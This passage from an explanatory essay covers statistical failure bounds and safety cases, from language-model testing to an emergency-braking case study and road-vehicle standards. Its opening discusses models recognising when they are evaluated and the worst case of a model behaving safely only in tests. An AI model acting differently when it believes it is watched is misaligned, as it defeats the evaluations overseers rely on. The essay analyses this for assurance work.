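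*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models distinguish evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. The score is the probability of ranking a random evaluation as more test-like than a random sample of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

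Such a score c also sets a minimum for the total variation distance between test prompts and real ones, which is otherwise very hard to estimate for text:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − c)).

For c = 0.83, the distance is at least 0.42, ignoring sampling error. The inequality in the opening section adds this distance to the failure rate in testing, so for this collection of prompts its upper limit on the failure rate in use can't fall below 42%, however many tests pass.

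The inequality assumes the worst case, in which a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test. A model may instead recognise a test and behave as usual, and Needham and colleagues measured only recognition. But a model that is safe only in tests would produce the same clean record as one that is safe everywhere, so more clean tests of the same kind can't show which it is.

### Sampling real use

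Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial with real users. If a developer replays a recorded prompt exactly, a model that gives a single response receives the same text as in real use and cannot distinguish the two. The Clopper-Pearson bound then applies to the period and users that the sample represents.

A forecast may not apply for long, because attackers can adapt to a model and people find new uses as models improve, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The number of test conversations also remains a problem, since 100,000 without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 1 in 33,000, which still allows about 30 failures in a million uses. When failures are this rare, the judge's errors matter too. A judge program that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false alarms in a million responses, and someone has to find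 the few real failures among them.

Longer interactions are difficult to replay because the recorded user replies respond to the old model and stop making sense once the new model answers differently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) limit their estimates to single questions and models without intermediate reasoning. They note that longer conversations would require a model of how users respond. An agent also needs working websites, files and accounts, and if the tester simulates these, the simulation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

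Developers can also keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in current use and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive, which makes the forecast less vulnerable to changes in how people use the model. This can give an early warning if the worst prompts become gradually more dangerous, but not if a phrase that occurs in one prompt in 50,000 always triggers the failure, because the first prompt that contains it already produces the harmful output.

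## An emergency braking system: putting sampled bounds into a safety case

A bound on the failure rate of a language model or a car doesn't by itself show whether the system is safe enough to release. Someone has to argue from the bound to that decision, usually in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Vin and colleagues designed ScenicProver to build such arguments from a mixture of proofs, test results and assumptions. Their main example is an automatic emergency brake that must always keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front.

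The car measures this distance with a radar, a laser and a camera that relies on machine learning. Its software takes the median of the three readings, and the controller brakes fully when the median falls below a danger threshold. In the case study, Vin and colleagues replace each sensor with a simple model of its errors. The radar sometimes reads too high, especially behind a narrow car. The laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow, and the camera adds a little random noise to the true distance. The example shows how different kinds of evidence combine, but it doesn't run a neural network.

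### Contracts for the components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component must do and under which conditions. It is a pair (A, G) of temporal logic formulas, and a run satisfies it unless the assumption A is true and the guarantee G is false. For the laser, A is that there is no rain or snow, and G is that the reading stays within 0.1 metres of the true distance. In rain or snow, the laser satisfies this contract whatever it reports, so the safety case needs other evidence for those conditions.

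| Component | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Accurate to 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide | Assumed, from the manufacturer |
| Laser | Accurate to 0.1 metres without rain or snow | Assumed, from the manufacturer |
| Median | Output follows a stated formula | Proved |
| Sensors and median together, in all other conditions | Accurate to 0.1 metres | Tested in simulation |
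| Speedometer | Exact speed | Assumed |
| Controller | Full braking below the danger threshold | Proved |
| Brakes | Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount per step | Assumed, with a probability of at least 99% at 99.9% confidence |

Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The median of three numbers never lies outside the range between any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the truth, the median is too, however wrong the camera is.

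Another proof shows that the contracts together keep the car more than 5 metres from the one in front. It assumes that the car starts at rest and far enough away, that it stays in a lane, and that neither car drives too fast or changes speed too abruptly. If the car in front hits a lorry and stops too abruptly, the last assumption is false, so the run satisfies the contract even if the car behind crashes too. The probability of satisfying the contract is therefore not the probability of avoiding a crash in ordinary traffic.

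### Adding failures and multiplying them

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Both therefore hold with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1,

however their failures are related. The same rule works for confidence levels. If two bounds each hold with 99% confidence, both hold with at least 98% confidence, or 98.01% if the evidence for them is independent. With twenty such bounds, the guaranteed confidence falls to 80%. An assessor who wants 95% overall would need 99.75% for each of the twenty.

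When two contracts cover different conditions, ScenicProver takes a weighted average. The manufacturers' guarantees both apply in about 34% of the sampled conditions, where the argument treats the measured distance as always accurate. In the other 66%, testing gives a lower bound of 93.34%. The bound for all conditions is therefore 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.9334, or about 95.6%. Combining this with the 99% for the brakes gives about 94.6% for the whole system.

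Multiplying failure rates is riskier. Suppose the perception software misses one obstacle in 10,000, and a separate monitor misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10 million encounters. Without independence, the joint rate can be as high as the smaller of the two rates, one in 10,000. If dense fog hides an obstacle from both in one encounter out of 20,000, the joint rate is at least 500 times the rate calculated by multiplying, even though each component's own miss rate is unchanged.

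A tester can check for this by running the monitor on obstacles that the perception software has missed. If the monitor catches all 299 of 299 randomly drawn misses, it fails on fewer than 1% of them, with 95% confidence, and the joint failure rate is below one in a million. But the tester needs about 3 million encounters to collect 299 natural misses, which is as many as it would take to establish the same limit by testing both components together.

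### What eight hours of testing achieved

Vin and colleagues compared two ways of using eight hours of simulation. One tested the measured distance in all conditions, and the other tested it only in conditions that the manufacturers' guarantees don't cover.

| | Tested in all conditions | Tested outside the guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Results counted | 3,594 | 5,519, of which 3,643 simulated |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
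| Observed failure rate | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Both system bounds have 99.8% confidence. Vin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the guarantees, which let them focus testing on the uncertain conditions. They report that 15 minutes of this testing gave a stronger result than eight hours of testing in all conditions.

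The counts suggest another explanation for most of the improvement. If the radar and laser always met their guarantees in the simulator, every failure would occur outside the guaranteed conditions and both tests would measure the same overall failure rate, but the observed rates are more than five standard errors apart. If both tests had a failure rate of 6.1%, the additional results would have raised the system's bound only to about 91.8%. Either the tests differed in some other way, or the simulated sensors broke their guarantees in roughly 7.5% of the runs where the argument assumes they never do, in which case the argument does not support the 94.59% bound.

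According to the paper, the first test treats the system as a monolith, but the published safety case still uses the proof for the controller and the assumption about the brakes. The test also counts a run as a failure if the measured distance is ever off by more than 0.1 metres, even if the cars are far apart. A test that counted a run as a failure only if the car came within 5 metres of the other might have given a much higher bound in the same eight hours.

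The team's second example, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, allows a fairer comparison because the baseline tests the whole drone. In the baseline, the drone completed 1,752 runs without a failure, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of success, at 99.9% confidence. The alternative relied on assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands in 53% of conditions and tested only the other 47%. After 1,738 runs without a failure, its lower bound was 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure rate therefore fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, roughly in proportion to the share of conditions left to test.

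The baseline's one advantage was that about 930 of its runs took place in the conditions covered by the assumptions and would have exposed serious errors in those assumptions. A developer can keep some of this protection with far fewer runs. In the braking example, 30 runs in those conditions would have had a 90% chance of producing at least one failure if the failure rate were 7.5%.

### Claims that a sampled bound depends on

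*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses statistical testing to show how a safety case develops under criticism. The example begins with a test report and a claimed probability of failure. A reviewer objects that "passed N tests" proves little, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count. The engineers therefore change the claim to N tests in a row without a failure and no other failures observed. They also have to show that the program judging each test is correct, that the test procedure is sound, and that the tested software is the software in use.

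For the emergency brake, the bound depends on five claims, and each is open to doubt.

| Claim | Doubt in the braking example |
|---|---|
| The formula expresses the intended requirement | The published formula for the median is wrong |
| The sampled conditions match those in use | The developers chose the mix of weather and vehicle widths |
| The test runs are valid | The simulator rejected 559 of 4,153 samples in the first test |
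| The system hasn't changed since the test | A new controller would change the speeds and distances at which the sensors operate |
| The system detects when it leaves its design domain | A real car may exceed the assumed speeds or meet abrupt braking |

The median of three readings is the smallest of their three pairwise maximums. The formula in the paper's appendix includes the maximum of the first and second readings twice and omits that of the first and third. For readings of 10, 30 and 20 metres, it gives 30 instead of 20. This may be a printing error, and the 0.1-metre guarantee still follows if the first two readings come from the radar and the laser. But a proof checker can't catch such a mistake, because it checks that the component follows the formula without checking that the formula gives the median.

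The rejected samples don't affect the bound if the simulator discarded them for reasons unrelated to the sensors. If it tended to discard runs that would have failed, the bound is too high. Counting every rejected sample as a failure, which is the worst case, would lower the observed pass rate from 93.9% to 81.2%.

Vin and colleagues argue that contracts make updates easier, because engineers only have to retest or re-prove the components that have changed. This helps with a network that the developer retrains often. However, their rule for combining bounds requires all of them to refer to the same distribution of runs. A new controller can therefore invalidate the old bound for the sensors, but not a proof that covers every possible run.

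The car needs a run-time monitor, as in the TaxiNet studies, to detect when it leaves its design domain. The simulator records the weather and the width of the car in front, but a real car has to measure them. The calculation also has to include the monitor's miss rate.

### Recording doubts and answering them

Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt that could overturn a claim a defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, and the rejected samples might be an example. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a radar error in conditions where the manufacturer guarantees accuracy. Engineers record each defeater in the safety case and then show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or knowingly accept what remains as a residual doubt. They can also ask a separate team to build a countercase, which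 argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

To judge whether evidence is worth including, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they discuss is

[ P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c) ] / [ P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c) ],

where e is the evidence and c the claim. Take 2,995 clean runs as the evidence. A system that fails once in 100,000 runs has a 97% chance of producing them, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 5% chance, so the measure is about 0.9. But if the program that judges the runs never reports a failure, both systems are certain to produce a clean record and the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers like these.

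They also separate the uncertainty due to random sampling from doubts about the test itself. Suppose an assessor treats a 95% confidence level as a degree of belief, which strictly it isn't, and is 90% sure that the test procedure is sound. The 5% and 10% doubts add up to at most 15%, which leaves at least 85% confidence in the claim. Raising the 95% to 99.9% with extra runs would increase that minimum to 89.9%, but no number of runs would guarantee more than 90%. In later work, the two authors argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

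The method doesn't determine how much doubt is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within a day. It treats the remaining doubt as minor because that doubt concerns how quickly the monitoring detects an attack, not whether it does. According to the paper, practitioners have to choose thresholds for each system and its risks.

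### What the standards require

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without any equipment fault, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian. Its scope includes emergency braking systems. Developers set an acceptance criterion for the risk, such as one accident per X kilometres, and a validation target for showing that they meet it, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. Tests and other examination must show with "a sufficient level of confidence" that the criterion is met, but the standard's definition doesn't give a percentage. If the criterion is one hazardous event in 10,000 hours and the developer chooses 95% confidence, the target is about 30,000 hours of driving without such an event.

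The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios and calls for an evaluation of the residual risk from each, so passing every test in a catalogue isn't enough. Work on a revision began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles* project page. ISO's *Road vehicles* entry lists the revision as an early working draft as of 3 July 2026, so the 2022 edition is still current.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), is a publicly available specification, not a full International Standard, that covers vehicle systems that use AI. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of its requirements. Every test of an AI component needs pass and fail criteria, and the tests must adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified range of inputs. Developers must report any failure to meet the requirements and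 any limits on where the system meets them. The listed requirements don't specify a sample size or a confidence level.

Hawkins illustrates them with a detector that must find stop signs in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of a sign. The choice of property matters because a detector could meet this requirement and still miss every frame of one sign in twenty. The verification images deliberately include extra difficult cases, some of them synthetic, so the pass rate doesn't estimate the detector's success rate in use.

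UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, also centres on a safety case and doesn't require a fixed number of test miles. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European aviation regulator EASA asks applicants for quantified bounds on how well a model generalises beyond its training data.

### Scenario coverage

Hawkins also requires images for every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The example's categories give up to 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or about 1,200 of each type if split evenly, which is fewer than one per combination. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of stop signs in each combination, a tester would need at least 299 images for each, or about 517,000 in total.

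Because testing so many combinations is impractical, *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes focusing on a few risky conditions and reporting how well the data cover each. A language model suggests conditions, and engineers review them. Simple rules tag images with conditions such as low light or a pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle. Each condition has a weight based on the severity of a missed hazard, how often the condition occurs, how hard the hazard is to detect, and the risk of relying too much on good average results. A program then selects the images with the highest total weight.

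In a trial with 1,000 driving images and a small pedestrian detector, Hüger selected 200 images in this way. The detector missed at least one pedestrian under a risky condition in 98.5% of them, compared with 34.0% of 200 randomly chosen images. Most of this difference arises because only 366 of the 1,000 images had a risk tag, and an image without one couldn't count as a critical failure. Random selection from only the tagged images would have scored about 93%. The detector missed 87.3% of all pedestrians in the selected images and 95.5% in the random ones.

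The coverage figures are more useful for a safety case. Only two of the 1,000 images had the night tag and three had the glare tag, so the trial provides almost no evidence about either condition, whatever the overall score. The tags can also hide gaps, because the program identifies small or distant pedestrians from the detector's own output and may not tag those the detector misses. Hüger acknowledges that the tags can share the detector's weaknesses.

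### Situations that nobody has sampled

Engineers disagree about how much of a safety argument a sampled bound can support. In the nuclear applications that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, random tests drawn from the operational profile directly support a claimed probability of failure. This is reasonable when a system has a narrow task and engineers know what demands it will face. Vin and colleagues rely on sampling only for the parts they can't prove or reasonably assume, and put a proved safety filter between the throttle controller and the brakes. Hüger similarly argues that assessors should consider the vehicle's architecture and other safety mechanisms when they judge gaps in the test data.

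Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, stresses that a car will eventually meet a very large number of rare situations. Each may be too rare to appear in testing, but together they can account for much of the risk.

Finding and fixing failures may not reduce the failure rate much. Suppose there are 10,000 different situations that the car can't handle, and each occurs once in 10 million trips. The car then fails on one trip in 1,000. A million test trips would reveal about 950 of these situations. If the developer fixed all of those without introducing new faults, the failure rate would fall by less than 10%.

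Random sampling can measure this kind of risk even though it can't identify each situation. The million trips would include about 1,000 failures, enough to estimate the total rate precisely. The tester could also estimate the risk from situations that haven't appeared yet by dividing the number of situations seen exactly once by the number of trips. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Here, about 905 situations would appear once, which gives an estimate of 905 in a million. This matches the failure rate that would remain after the repairs.

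The calculation works only if the trips come from actual driving conditions. In a simulator, a situation nobody has programmed has a probability of zero, so it contributes neither to the failure count nor to Good's estimate. A catalogue of scenarios has the same gap. Koopman's objection is therefore strongest when the evidence comes mainly from simulation. Road testing includes situations nobody thought of, but a developer would need hundreds of millions of miles to measure their contribution to deaths.
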